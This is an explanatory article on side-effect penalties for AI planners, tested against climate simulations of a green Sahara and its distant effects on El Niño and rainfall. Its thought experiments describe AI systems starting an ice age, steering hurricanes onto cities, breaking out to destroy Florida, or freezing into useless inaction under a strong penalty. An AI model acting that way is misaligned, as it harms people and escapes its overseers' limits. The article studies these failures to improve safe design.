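# Can impact measures for AI planners detect distant, delayed and nonlinear side effects? A test using climate models of a green Sahara

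## Side-effect penalties, teleconnections and the planner used as an example

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI agent changes the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward so that, when two ways of doing a task have similar rewards, the less disruptive one scores higher. This is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. Since 2017, researchers have proposed a handful of these measures and tested them mostly in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares, where any damage the agent does is nearby, happens soon and remains visible.

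Climate is very different, because changing the land surface in one region can alter rainfall on another continent, sometimes decades later, and doubling the change doesn't reliably double the effect. The questions here are whether existing impact measures would detect such effects and, if they did, whether the agent would act differently. No published study seems to have run an impact measure inside a climate model, so combining the two is new analysis, and any figure labelled a toy number is invented for illustration.

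In the running example, a group of governments tells an AI planner to raise rainfall and farm output in North Africa, and the planner proposes covering much of the Sahara with vegetation. Judged by the task alone, this is a decent idea, since a vegetated Sahara gets more rain in climate simulations. The same simulations show changes in the Pacific and South America that the governments did not request. In recent decades, people have proposed re-greening the Sahara and the Sahel (the dry belt along the desert's southern edge) as geoengineering. *The Greening of the Sahara* (2020), a review of the region's past and future climate, covers such proposals.

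### The vase and the formula

In the standard example of a side effect, an agent must get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward measures only speed, so the agent scores highest by taking that path and breaking the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this example to ask how a designer could prevent such damage without writing a separate rule for each object.

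Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why the list of rules would never end. A complete reward has one part about the task and another about the environment, and the second has to cover everything that should stay as it is. Penalising change in general is a crude substitute for the environment part. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change will usually make things worse.

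In slightly simplified notation, the agent receives at each step

r(s, a) − β · d(x, b)

Here s is the state of the world before the agent acts, a is the action, and r(s, a) is the task reward for taking a in s. The state that follows is x, and the baseline b is the state or future the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d turns the difference between x and b into a number, and β, which is zero or larger, sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. The best-known choices of d are relative reachability, which is based on the states an agent can still reach, and attainable utility preservation, which is based on how well it could still pursue other goals.

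Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why a designer might subtract a penalty rather than forbid irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a flat ban would rule it out however much the cook wanted it. With a sensible β, an agent would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it would not walk through the vase to save a second or two.

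The formula does not distinguish intended changes from unintended ones, so extra rain over the Sahara adds to d just as a drought in Brazil does. A distant change that people would welcome might add to d too. Lindner and colleagues make the related complaint that impact can be neutral or even good, which a measure of size alone ignores. The formula protects the vase because the vase is easy to avoid. It is much less clear whether the distant effects of a green Sahara are like the vase or like the eggs. If no version of the plan brings the rain without disturbing the Pacific, the planner can only shrink the plan, drop it or accept the penalty.

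Side-effect penalties are also used outside gridworlds, with a similar trade-off. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests agents built on language models that grant one another favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. Penalising the damaging favours cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

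Three baselines recur in this literature. The starting state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), some kind of do-nothing comparison remains the common choice. One reason is that the starting state baseline would penalise the planner for all the global warming that other people's emissions cause while it works. In tests, though, each baseline has led to its own kind of bad behaviour.

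The stepwise version cannot detect delayed effects on its own. The day after planting, the Sahara has practically the same climate with seedlings as without them. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent takes no further action. One rollout starts from the world with the latest action and the other from the world without it, and the penalty depends on how the two futures differ.

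### How shrubs in a desert change the weather elsewhere

Shrubs are darker than sand and, as long as they have water, damper. *Vegetation–climate feedbacks across scales* (Miralles, Vilà‐Guerau de Arellano and colleagues, 2025) describes how energy enters and leaves the land surface. The ground gains energy from sunlight and from heat radiated downward by the air, and it loses some by reflection and by its own radiation. Nearly all the rest either evaporates water or warms the air directly. Plants change both how much energy remains and how it is divided. Dark leaves reflect less sunlight, which leaves more energy at the surface, and leaves that release water shift more of that energy into evaporation. Plants also roughen the surface, which slows the wind and stirs the air above.

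Suppose a patch of desert receives 250 watts of sunlight per square metre. If it reflects 30%, it absorbs 175 watts. Shrubs that reflect 15% would absorb 212.5 watts. Across a desert, that is a lot of extra heating, and it strengthens the West African monsoon, the summer wind that carries moist air inland from the Atlantic. More rain then supports more plants.

Dust is also part of the loop, because vegetated ground emits less of it. *Impacts of dust reduction on the northward expansion of the African monsoon* reports simulations that changed vegetation and dust in turn. The results came closer to the evidence of ancient climate only when both were changed. Counterintuitively, northern Africa absorbs more sunlight in simulations with a green Sahara but has a cooler surface in summer, because the stronger monsoon more than offsets the warming from the darker ground.

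A teleconnection is a link through the atmosphere or ocean by which a change in one region alters the climate of a distant one. Air that rises over a wetter North Africa must sink elsewhere, and it changes large-scale circulation on the way. *Mid-Holocene El Niño Southern Oscillation variability* traces a path from the greener Sahara through a warmer tropical Atlantic to the Pacific, where year-to-year swings weaken, with up to 18% additional weakening due to vegetation alone. Distant changes also affect the Sahara. In *Remote Vegetation Feedbacks and the Mid-Holocene Green Sahara*, larger forests in Eurasia pull the tropical rain belt northward and bring rain to northern Africa. The planner's do-nothing future therefore depends partly on what happens to forests thousands of kilometres away.

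*Global climate impact of land-surface change driven by radiative effects* (de Vrese, Brovkin and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that help show which effects stay local. Each run either raised the land's reflectivity by about 0.15 or removed nearly all limits on evaporation in one broad band of latitudes, and was compared with an unmodified control. Evaporation strongly affected local temperatures, but these effects almost cancelled in the global average. The average changed with the share of sunlight the whole planet reflects, by roughly 0.4 degrees for each watt per square metre. Most of the changes in northern bands also pushed the tropical rain belt south. The simulated changes were meant to cool the land, whereas darkening a desert does the reverse, and the results come from a single model whose cloud responses aren't linear. Still, a planner working on North African rainfall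 would need to take shifts in the rain belt seriously.

### One model, run twice

Nobody has a second Earth on which to leave the Sahara alone. Climate scientists get around this by running the same model twice, once with a change and once without, and taking the difference. Gaetani, Messori and colleagues (2024), in *Mid-Holocene climate at mid-latitudes*, provide a well-documented example. Their model is coupled, which means that its atmosphere and ocean influence each other, and they analysed three runs:

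- a pre-industrial run, with the orbit and the desert of recent centuries;
- a run with the Earth's orbit of 6,000 years ago and the same desert;
- a run with that old orbit and a green Sahara.

For the green Sahara, the modellers placed evergreen shrubs from 11 to 33 degrees north and from the Atlantic coast to about the longitude of Sudan. That lowered the ground's reflectivity from 0.30 to 0.15. They also cut the dust in the air by 80%, which raised rainfall by around 30% compared with vegetation alone.

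Subtracting the second run from the third isolates the effect of the greening. Subtracting the first from the third would wrongly attribute the orbit's effects to the shrubs. In winter, for example, the westerly winds over the North Atlantic shift slightly in both runs with the old orbit, and adding vegetation makes no significant further difference. In summer, however, the greening shifts the high-altitude winds over both the North Pacific and the North Atlantic, and parts of North America become drier.

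In terms of the penalty formula, the run with the desert left alone is an inaction baseline, the run with shrubs is the actual state, and d would be computed from the difference between them. Climate scientists have been making the comparison that an impact measure requires, for their own reasons. *Remote impacts of the mid-Holocene Green Sahara* (Tiwari, Pausata and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison in five coupled models to look for effects on South American rainfall and on the tropical Pacific and Atlantic.

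The Green Sahara makes a better test than an invented scenario because it happened. Vegetation covered much of today's desert from roughly 11,000 to 5,000 years ago; *How abruptly did the Holocene Green Sahara end?* (Claussen et al., 2026) gives a slightly wider range of 11,500 to 4,500. Slow variations in the Earth's orbit had strengthened summer sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere, and feedbacks from soil, plants, lakes and the ocean amplified the effect. The change was about as large as the one the planner proposes. Scientists can also check models against the evidence it left in pollen, old lake levels and dust on the sea floor. Most simulations represent the mid-Holocene, around 6,000 years ago.

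Those checks give mixed results. In *On the Remote Impacts of Mid-Holocene Saharan Vegetation on South American Hydroclimate*, four coupled models match the evidence better in both northern Africa and South America when they include the vegetation. Gaetani and colleagues found no such improvement at the middle latitudes. Claims about tropical rain are therefore better supported than claims about the weather in places such as Europe.

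### What the simulations hold fixed

These results may not carry over directly to a planner working today, because most of the runs use the orbit of 6,000 years ago, usually with greenhouse gases near pre-industrial levels. The difference between the runs therefore shows the effect of shrubs on a monsoon already strengthened by more intense summer sunlight than today's. This wouldn't matter if the response were linear, because the same shrubs would add the same amount to any starting climate, but the feedbacks described above give little reason to expect a linear response. A green Sahara now might have weaker effects than the simulated one, or effects in different places.

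In most runs, the modellers also prescribe the vegetation, placing shrubs on the map and keeping them there regardless of rainfall. This partly suits the example, because a planner that plants and tends a desert also imposes vegetation from outside. But the simulation leaves out the water that tending would take, and it can't show whether the plants would survive once the tending stopped. The second omission is awkward for an impact measure because an inaction rollout is meant to predict what happens after the agent stops.

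Some climate models simulate their own vegetation, and PMIP4's *Design for the mid-Holocene run*, the common protocol for these simulations, allows vegetation to be either simulated or prescribed. *End of Green Sahara amplified mid- to late Holocene megadroughts*, which links the loss of Saharan vegetation to drought in mainland Southeast Asia, acknowledges that interactive vegetation and dust might be more appropriate. However, models with interactive vegetation differ in how suddenly the green period ends. Gaetani and colleagues call their design "highly idealised", though the pollen and dust records support its broad outline.

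### Four questions for every case

An impact measure can fail on the Sahara at several different points, and the repair depends on which one it is. The same questions therefore apply to each distant effect:

1. Does the planner's description of the world include the affected quantity?
2. Does its world model, the means by which it predicts what its actions will cause, predict the effect?
3. Does the comparison reach far enough in time?
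4. Does the penalty change which plan the planner chooses?

The description of the world matters because d can only compare what the description includes. One early proposal, which Naiff and Goel (2023) review in *Low-impact agency*, would use billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. A real planner would probably track far fewer, and global average temperature, though an obvious choice, would not be enough here. The mid-Holocene differed only slightly from the pre-industrial climate in global average temperature, but its regional and seasonal differences were large. A planner that tracked only the global average would therefore record a green Sahara as a minor event.

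Including a quantity doesn't help if the forecast for it is wrong. Naiff and Goel treat the prediction model as a separate part of the problem, alongside the baseline and the measure of impact. It is easy to overlook in a gridworld, where a move has few consequences and an agent can learn them by trying. A planner can't practise on the climate in this way, and existing models have a known bias in the quantity it was told to raise. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, includes the extra summer rain over mid-Holocene North Africa because successive generations of models have produced too little of it. To pass, a model has to add at least half a millimetre a day, averaged over the region. A planner that relied on a model with this bias would underestimate how much rain its plan would add, and might well underestimate the rain's distant effects.

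The climate in the simulations by Gaetani and colleagues took 100 to 200 simulated years to settle, and they analysed only the last 30 years of about 300. Their results therefore describe the settled climate but don't show when people in North America would first notice a change. A planner whose rollouts stop after 20 years might correctly find only a small deviation over that period.

The penalty is meant to influence which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the planner could instead improve irrigation on existing farms, which would earn less reward but cause much less disturbance. Let the deviation for the Sahara plan be 0.8 when the measure counts distant effects and 0.3 when it misses them.

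| Toy numbers, with β = 10 | Task reward | Deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green the Sahara, all effects counted | 10 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Green the Sahara, distant effects missed | 10 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Improve existing farms | 6 | 0.1 | 5 |

When every effect is counted, the planner chooses to improve the farms. When the distant effects are missing, it chooses to plant the desert, because the penalty takes only 3 points off that plan's score. Detecting all the effects isn't enough if β is too low. At a β of 5, the Sahara plan still wins by 6 to 5.5 with all its effects counted. The designer could compensate for the missing effects by raising β above 20, which would make the farms win again. But a higher β lowers every project's score in proportion to its measured deviation, even if the project has no distant effects.

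## Chaotic weather and the data centre that needs cooling

The irrigation plan could beat the Sahara plan because its deviation was smaller. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in it grow into large ones. A badly chosen deviation measure would therefore give almost every plan the same value, whether the plan was to green the Sahara or build a bus shelter. The penalty would then have no influence on which plan the planner chooses. This problem has to be solved before any question about distant rainfall can be addressed.

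### Two test cases

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who hosts the podcast AXRP, wrote two test cases in which an AI system has to cool a data centre on Earth. Almost any act there shifts nearly every air molecule and changes the weather on any given day. In one case, the system can do nothing, cool the data centre normally, or start an ice age. The ice age cools the data centre more efficiently and displaces the molecules just as much as normal cooling does.

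The system should cool the data centre normally. Doing nothing out of caution isn't sensible here, because every other task disturbs the air too, and the system would have to refuse them all. But if the deviation measure adds up the displacement of molecules, the system never chooses to cool the data centre normally.

| Toy numbers | Task reward | Deviation | Score at β = 5 | Score at β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
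| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 10 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| Start an ice age | 12 | 1 | 7 | −3 |

Below a β of 12 the system starts an ice age, and above 12 it does nothing. It doesn't choose normal cooling at any β, because normal cooling and the ice age receive the same penalty. Filan proposes comparing averages over regions instead of individual molecules, or describing the world with the features that people use. An ice age changes average temperatures far more than cooling one building does.

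In the other, harder case, almost any act causes hurricanes in some places and prevents them in others, while the total stays roughly constant. Normal cooling sends a few hurricanes to uninhabited land of little economic value. The alternative is to engulf the industrial countries in hurricanes, which stops them emitting greenhouse gases and so makes the data centre easier to cool. Normal cooling is still the right choice, but a global count of hurricanes wouldn't favour it. The measure would need to weight storms over cities more heavily than storms over empty land, or detect that the system had steered the storms on purpose.

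In an interview on AXRP, Filan raised the same issue with Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability. Filan asked how a butterfly that changes next year's weather differs from a hurricane deliberately aimed at an important city, other than that people care about the hurricane. Krakovna replied that a measure containing no information about human values probably couldn't be useful. Designers could add that information through the description of the world or through weights on the options the measure tries to preserve. One objection is that a designer who has to teach the system human values anyway could skip the impact measure. Krakovna was unsure about that, but suggested that a separate low-impact term might make the reward easier for people to interpret.

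### The 2012 argument

Filan based both cases on an article about low-impact agents by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and writer. In 2012, Yudkowsky had already argued about chaos with Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, who had posted a proposal for measuring impact and asked for help with the mathematics.

In Armstrong's proposal, one AI writes the program for a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The first AI predicts what the world will be like if the program arrives and if it doesn't, and the penalty is the difference between the two predictions. Because no two detailed futures match exactly, Armstrong suggested grouping them by a huge number of measurements, such as every country's GDP and the volume of sewage pumped through every city.

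Yudkowsky thought that a penalty like this would push an AI to seize enormous power. The AI's existence changes the weather, so to keep the world on its baseline path it would have to cancel its own butterfly effects, perhaps with nanotechnology on a massive scale. In his example, an AI answers "yes" to a mathematical question, and someone who sees the answer sneezes, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realises this, it breaks out and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

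The article on low-impact agents also describes the opposite failure. If every act already incurs the maximum penalty, the agent faces no further penalty for putting a hurricane wherever it wants. Training might not reveal this, because an agent with a crude model of cause and effect would predict that most of its actions affect very little, and the penalty would seem to work. Once the agent understood physics well enough to realise that every action affects everything, the penalty would no longer affect its choices. In the article's slower version of the Florida story, an agent uses its first job to set up a weather-control system so that its later jobs won't disturb the weather.

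Which failure occurs seems to depend on how powerful the agent is. If it can't bring the weather back to the baseline path, the deviation is a constant and doesn't affect its decision. If it can, it can earn more reward by controlling the weather.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, defended part of Armstrong's idea. An AI can always do nothing, so if its task is worth at most 1 to it, it will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. The designer therefore needs a penalty that is at least 1 for massive nanotechnology and less than 1 for some useful plans. More importantly for weather, he pointed out that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. The movement of a few electrons may decide whether Florida has a hurricane, but the AI doesn't know which movement leads to which outcome. It gives the hurricane almost the same probability whichever movement occurs, so the penalty is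 close to zero.

In Christiano's model, whether a hurricane happens depends on a million events, and changing any one of them reverses the outcome. As a toy calculation, suppose the agent controls one event and is 90% sure of each of the others. With ten others, changing its own event shifts the probability it assigns to a hurricane by 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 percentage points. With a hundred others, the shift is about two in ten billion.

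Other people in the discussion objected that the hurricane still depends on the sneeze, whatever anyone believes about it. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophy paper about the butterfly effect, explains how both sides had a point. A tornado can depend on the flap of a wing, in that it wouldn't have happened otherwise, even though the flap doesn't change its probability. Theories of causation differ on whether the flap is then a cause, which the paper attributes to an indeterminacy in the ordinary concept. A designer can leave that question open and still let the system cool the data centre, by penalising changes in probability rather than everything that would have gone differently.

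The premise that any act rearranges the weather may also be too strong. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) conclude in *Butterfly effects* that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because a disturbance that small dissipates at the molecular level. But a data centre gives off far more energy than a butterfly, so the premise is more likely to hold in Filan's cases.

Christiano's reply doesn't cover effects that the agent can foresee. Participants in the 2012 discussion imagined an answer that supplies a missing proof, which leads to new physics and then to a new energy technology. An AI that could predict this chain would find a large impact however it answered, and Yudkowsky argued that one such case would be enough to bring the problem back. In his article, Yudkowsky also asks whether an agent that counts only foreseeable effects could release poison as long as it didn't know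 whom the poison would hurt. That depends on how the measure combines changes in probability. If the poison will kill one unknown person in a town of a million, each resident's risk of death rises by one in a million. A measure that counts only the largest change for any one person would register almost nothing, but one that adds up the changes would register one expected death.

### Inaction or weak restraint

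Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for impact penalties in general. In an environment that is highly sensitive to the agent's actions, the agent does nothing unless β is small, but a small β may make the penalty too weak to prevent harm. They add that this matters mainly when the environment is highly sensitive to typical actions, such as moving around, which an agent needs for most tasks. If it is highly sensitive only to something like firing a weapon, a penalty that prevents that action still lets the agent do most tasks.

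Better forecasting strengthens the agent's incentive to do nothing, because the agent can trace more of the consequences of each action. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend a weaker forecaster, since an agent must predict side effects to avoid them. They also doubt that a coarser description of the world would fully solve the problem. Chaos eventually changes coarse features too, such as whether it rains in a given city on a given day, and an advanced agent might replace the designer's description with a more detailed one of its own.

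Designers also can't count on finding a good β by trial and error. They commonly start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but if the steps are fixed, a single step can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the data-centre table, no value of β is good. Lindner and colleagues suggest one possible solution, which is to compare probabilities instead of single futures, an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017).

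### A chaotic system with three variables

A much simpler system than the atmosphere shows why averages help. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published these equations for a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(H − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed and direction in which the fluid turns over, and y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid. The variable z is how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. H is the strength of the heating, which Lorenz set to 28. At that setting the fluid reverses direction at irregular times and its motion never repeats.

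Suppose an agent can either shift x once by one millionth or permanently reduce the heating from 28 to 20. The baseline is how the fluid behaves if the agent does nothing. The figures that follow are toy numbers worked out from the equations' long-run behaviour.

After the tiny shift, the gap between the two runs grows on average by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.1 units of time. It stops growing after roughly 19 units, because the two states are then as far apart as two states picked at random from the fluid's history. With a shift 10,000 times larger, the gap would reach the same limit in about 8 units. With the heating reduced, the fluid moves irregularly for a while and then settles into a steady circulation.

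| Toy numbers | Typical distance from the untouched run | Long-run average of z |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fluid alone | 0 | 23.5 |
| Shift x by one millionth | 21 | 23.5 |
| Reduce the heating from 28 to 20 | 18 | 19 |

The tiny shift has more impact than removing over a quarter of the heating when impact is measured by distance. Comparing long-run averages gives the right order, since the average of z does not change after the shift but falls by 4.5 after the reduction. The shift leaves the average unchanged because of mixing, which *Causation Beyond Manipulation* explains with J. W. Gibbs's comparison to a drop of ink in a glass of water. The ink spreads evenly through the glass wherever it went in, and nearby starting states likewise spread over the same range of later states.

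Nobody can average over an infinite run, so some chance differences remain. Climate scientists reduce them with long simulations or with an ensemble, a set of many simulations with slightly different starting conditions. *Does butterfly affect?* recommends judging a butterfly the same way, by how far it shifts the whole range of possible worlds, and predicts that one flap would typically be too small to distinguish from the background noise.

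Lorenz's own equations contain an exception. At the lower heating, the fluid can settle into a steady circulation in either direction, and a tiny shift made early enough can determine which. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly says that a chaotic system can be predicted through its statistics only if they are stationary and the system does not have several stable patterns.

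### Ordinary hurricanes turned into Sandy

Christiano's reply works best when the agent can't predict what its small disturbances will do. According to AI Impacts, no intelligence could forecast the weather more than about ten days ahead, and anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily. But an agent could still foresee the effects of different disturbances several days ahead and choose the disturbance it wants.

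In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for such disturbances in a weather model. They wanted to turn ordinary hurricanes into storms like Sandy, which swerved west into New Jersey in 2012 and killed more than a hundred people. Their main example was Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Nova Scotia in 2022. They started from a reconstruction of the atmosphere two days before Fiona's landfall and used NeuralGCM, a model that combines conventional physics with machine learning. Over 1,000 rounds, an algorithm adjusted the starting conditions to produce very low pressure near where Sandy had come ashore, with a penalty for large adjustments.

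In the altered simulation, Fiona kept close to its original track for about a day and a half, then turned sharply towards the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered run and 940 for Sandy. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The same method also turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms, with pressures between 922 and 936.

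Hakim and Agrawal then ran 1,000 simulations of Fiona with random changes of similar size, and none came close to the same result. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) points out that random changes to one storm can't sample all the starting conditions that end in a Sandy-like landfall, so its own simulations work from the final state. The contrast between Hakim and Agrawal's two experiments matters for an impact measure because an agent that disturbs the air without a plan leaves the odds of a disaster about the same, while one that searches for the right disturbance might change them completely.

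This result is a long way from a weather weapon. The most effective changes were mostly outside the hurricane, in a jet-stream trough hundreds of kilometres across. The study changes temperatures and winds in a computer model and doesn't address what machine could change them in the real atmosphere. The model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, although finer-grid versions started from the same conditions still produced a storm stronger than Sandy. The trough also became about as cold as any on record for the time of year, so the altered storm may be very improbable, but Hakim and Agrawal don't estimate its probability.

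Hakim and Agrawal's penalty on large adjustments resembles an impact penalty that measures only the immediate change in the world, as the stepwise inaction baseline does without rollouts. When they made the penalty five times stronger, the search still found a storm about as deep as Sandy, and when they made it ten times stronger, the storm's pressure was 950 hPa. An agent could stay within a strict limit on immediate disturbance and still cause a catastrophe two days later.

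A penalty based on the agent's beliefs would do better. An agent that aims a hurricane at New Jersey has to expect it to arrive, so the probability it assigns to that storm rises from almost nothing to something large, and so does the penalty. For this to work, the penalty must use forecasts as good as the ones the agent plans with. Calculating it with a cruder world model that leaves out butterfly effects, as people do when they judge their own actions, would get around chaos, but a capable agent could then do its damage through the effects that the model omits.

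### Weather and climate in the Sahara

Within weeks of the planner's first planting, the weather in many places would probably differ from what it would have been without the planting. The same would be true if the planner improved the irrigation on existing farms instead. A day-by-day comparison of a single forecast with the plan and a single forecast without it would soon show about the same deviation for either plan, so the deviation gives no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

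The lasting effect of a green Sahara is more like a change to the heating in Lorenz's model. For as long as the plants survive, the darker ground changes the range of possible weather as well as the order in which it occurs. That is why Gaetani and colleagues compared 30-year averages. As a toy example, if a region's annual rainfall has a standard deviation of 20 millimetres, two single years would typically differ by about 28 millimetres by chance, enough to hide a lasting loss of 15 millimetres. If the years are independent, two 30-year averages would typically differ by only about 5 millimetres by chance, so the same loss would be much easier to detect.

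Hurricanes need the same treatment. Filan's case holds their total number roughly constant. Simulations of a green Sahara change the number in the Atlantic, so even a simple count could detect a difference there if it covered enough years. However, a count over many years is a poor defence against deliberate steering, because one Sandy-like storm in 30 years adds only a thirtieth of a landfall to the annual average. A planner able to steer storms would therefore also need a check on how each action changes the probability of particular disasters over the next few days.

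## A weaker El Niño: comparing probabilities instead of single futures

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern Pacific near the equator that happens every few years and shifts rain and drought across much of the tropics. La Niña is a cooling of the same region. Climate scientists track both with the Niño 3.4 index, the surface temperature of a long strip of the central Pacific minus its normal value for the time of year. Because the index measures departures from normal, its long-run average is about zero however strong the swings are. The standard deviation, the typical size of a departure, measures their strength.

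Long-run averages were enough to rank the two disturbances of Lorenz's fluid, but they don't capture the change in the Pacific well, because in simulations a green Sahara mainly narrows the range of the index. The planner therefore needs a deviation measure that compares whole ranges of possible futures. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several.

### El Niño with and without a green Sahara

In *Greening of the Sahara suppressed ENSO activity during the mid-Holocene* (2017), Pausata, Zhang and colleagues ran the coupled model EC-Earth with a desert Sahara and with a green one. (ENSO, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, is the technical name for the whole cycle.) They prescribed the same shrubs and dust cut of up to 80% as Gaetani and colleagues. They started the experiments from a 700-year pre-industrial simulation, ran them for another 300 to 400 years, and analyzed the last 200, after the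 climate had more or less settled.

| Orbit | Sahara | Dust | Standard deviation of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | Desert | Pre-industrial | 0.51 °C |
| 6,000 years ago | Desert | Pre-industrial | 10% lower |
| 6,000 years ago | Shrubs | Pre-industrial | 23% lower |
| 6,000 years ago | Shrubs | Reduced | 25% lower |
| Today's | Shrubs | Reduced | about 13% lower |

The bottom row is the most relevant to the planner, which has to work with today's orbit. Under the old orbit, the shrubs and cleaner air lower the standard deviation from 10% below the pre-industrial value to 25% below it, a cut of about 17% compared with a desert under the same orbit. Under today's orbit the cut is 13%, so the effect is somewhat weaker but doesn't depend on the stronger summer sunlight of the past. Greenhouse gases in that run stayed far below their present level, so it doesn't quite match the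 conditions in which the planner would plant.

Reducing the dust barely changed the size of the swings, but it shortened El Niño events. They were about 20% shorter with shrubs alone and nearly 50% shorter with both shrubs and less dust. A planner that tracked only the standard deviation would miss the dust's effect on duration.

### From the monsoon to the Pacific

The effect starts in the Atlantic. A green Sahara strengthens the West African monsoon, and the altered winds reduce the upwelling of cold deep water in the Gulf of Guinea. The eastern Atlantic near the equator becomes warmer in late summer, as it does during an Atlantic Niño, the Atlantic version of El Niño. Year-to-year temperature swings there also shrink, by about 40% in the run with today's orbit.

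The warmer Atlantic then alters the Walker circulation, in which air rises over the warmest parts of the tropics, flows along the equator at high altitude and sinks elsewhere. The circulation strengthens and shifts westward, so more air sinks over the central Pacific and spreads out at the surface. The trade winds blow from east to west, so this outflow strengthens them in the western Pacific and weakens them in the eastern Pacific. The weaker winds in the east bring up less cold water, and the boundary between the warm surface layer and the cold water below sinks.

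El Niño normally grows through a loop called the Bjerknes feedback. Warm water in the eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, weaker winds bring up less cold water, and the surface warms further. When the cold water lies deep, a change in the wind has less effect on the surface temperature, so the loop amplifies the warming less.

Independent evidence supports parts of this chain. Pausata and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with another model, in which holding the tropical Atlantic to its usual seasonal cycle also weakened El Niño. In their own pre-industrial run, the Walker circulation shifts west in years with an Atlantic Niño. The evidence for the last link is weaker. They calculate the strength of the Bjerknes feedback as 3.0 per year in the pre-industrial run, 2.65 with the old orbit and 2.5 once shrubs are added. The last figure has a standard error of 0.2, so the part of the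 weakening that they attribute to the shrubs could be chance.

A world model could also easily miss the effect. Many climate simulations save time by taking sea temperatures as given and calculating only the atmosphere. If the planner's world model worked this way, its Pacific sea temperatures would be the same with and without the shrubs, and every deviation measure would be zero for El Niño.

### How far the models agree

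The figure of up to 18% additional weakening from the Green Sahara alone comes from *Mid-Holocene El Niño Southern Oscillation variability reduced by northern African vegetation changes* (Tiwari, Pausata and colleagues, 2025), which compared five coupled models. In those models, the average state of the Pacific is also more like La Niña. In an earlier comparison, *Reduction in ENSO variability during the mid-Holocene* (Tiwari, Pausata and colleagues, 2023), El Niño was weaker in all four models when they included Green Sahara conditions.

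This agreement is encouraging, but the results are not all independent, because one of the four models is EC-Earth again and two of the others descend from the same American model. The green conditions also included lakes, soils and reduced dust, so shrubs may not account for all of the effect. These comparisons use the orbit of 6,000 years ago. Several models therefore support the direction of the effect, but the figure of 13% for today's orbit comes from one.

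Ancient corals, shells and lake sediments suggest that the real weakening was larger. According to Pausata and colleagues, these records imply that El Niño's variability was 30 to 60% lower in the mid-Holocene, while most models that change only the orbit give 5 to 15%. Adding a green Sahara closes part of the gap. *A millennium of cold-water coral habitat loss in the East Pacific* (Stewart, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer synthesis of corals and shells, which estimates that the variance fell by about 50% in the eastern Pacific and 80% in the central Pacific. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation would have fallen by about 29% and 55%.

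The timing fits less well. That synthesis covers 6,000 to 3,000 years ago, and the Sahara was already drying or dry for much of that time. In some of the coral and shell records, El Niño was even quietest at the end of the green period. A green Sahara is probably one of several causes of the weaker El Niño.

### A world with the AI and a world without it

Armstrong and Levinstein build on Armstrong's 2012 proposal and also use a random event that might block the signal that starts the AI. The AI assigns probabilities to what would happen if it were on and if it were off, and its penalty depends on how much the two sets differ.

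The world without the AI is hard to define. If the signal failed, the governments would probably notice and try again, or they might hire engineers to plant the desert anyway. The futures with and without the AI would then be almost the same, and the planner would receive hardly any penalty for a green Sahara. To avoid this, the designer would have to specify a world in which nobody replaces the AI.

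To describe each world, Armstrong and Levinstein would use millions or billions of measurements as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka and the night-time brightness of the South Pole. Worlds with the same readings count as the same world. One version of the penalty is

R = max | P(V | on) − P(V | off) |

Here V is one complete set of readings, and P is the probability the AI assigns to it with the AI on or off. The maximum runs over every possible set. The AI doesn't have to measure anything in Dhaka, because it only needs to predict how likely each reading is. The readings are varied to guard against a powerful AI, which should find it hard to take over the world without affecting at least some of them.

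Another version measures how important it is to know that the AI is on. If the AI has a low impact, this knowledge should matter little to anyone, whatever their goals. The measure uses a large collection of possible goals and calculates how much the expected success of each would change if someone learned that the AI was on. The penalty is the largest change for any goal, given any selection of other facts about the world.

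Climate scientists already estimate pairs of probability distributions like these. They run one ensemble of simulations with a green Sahara and another with a desert, which sample the possible futures with and without the planting. Because the runs in each ensemble start from different conditions, disturbances unrelated to the shrubs average out. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that made such a comparison in practice.

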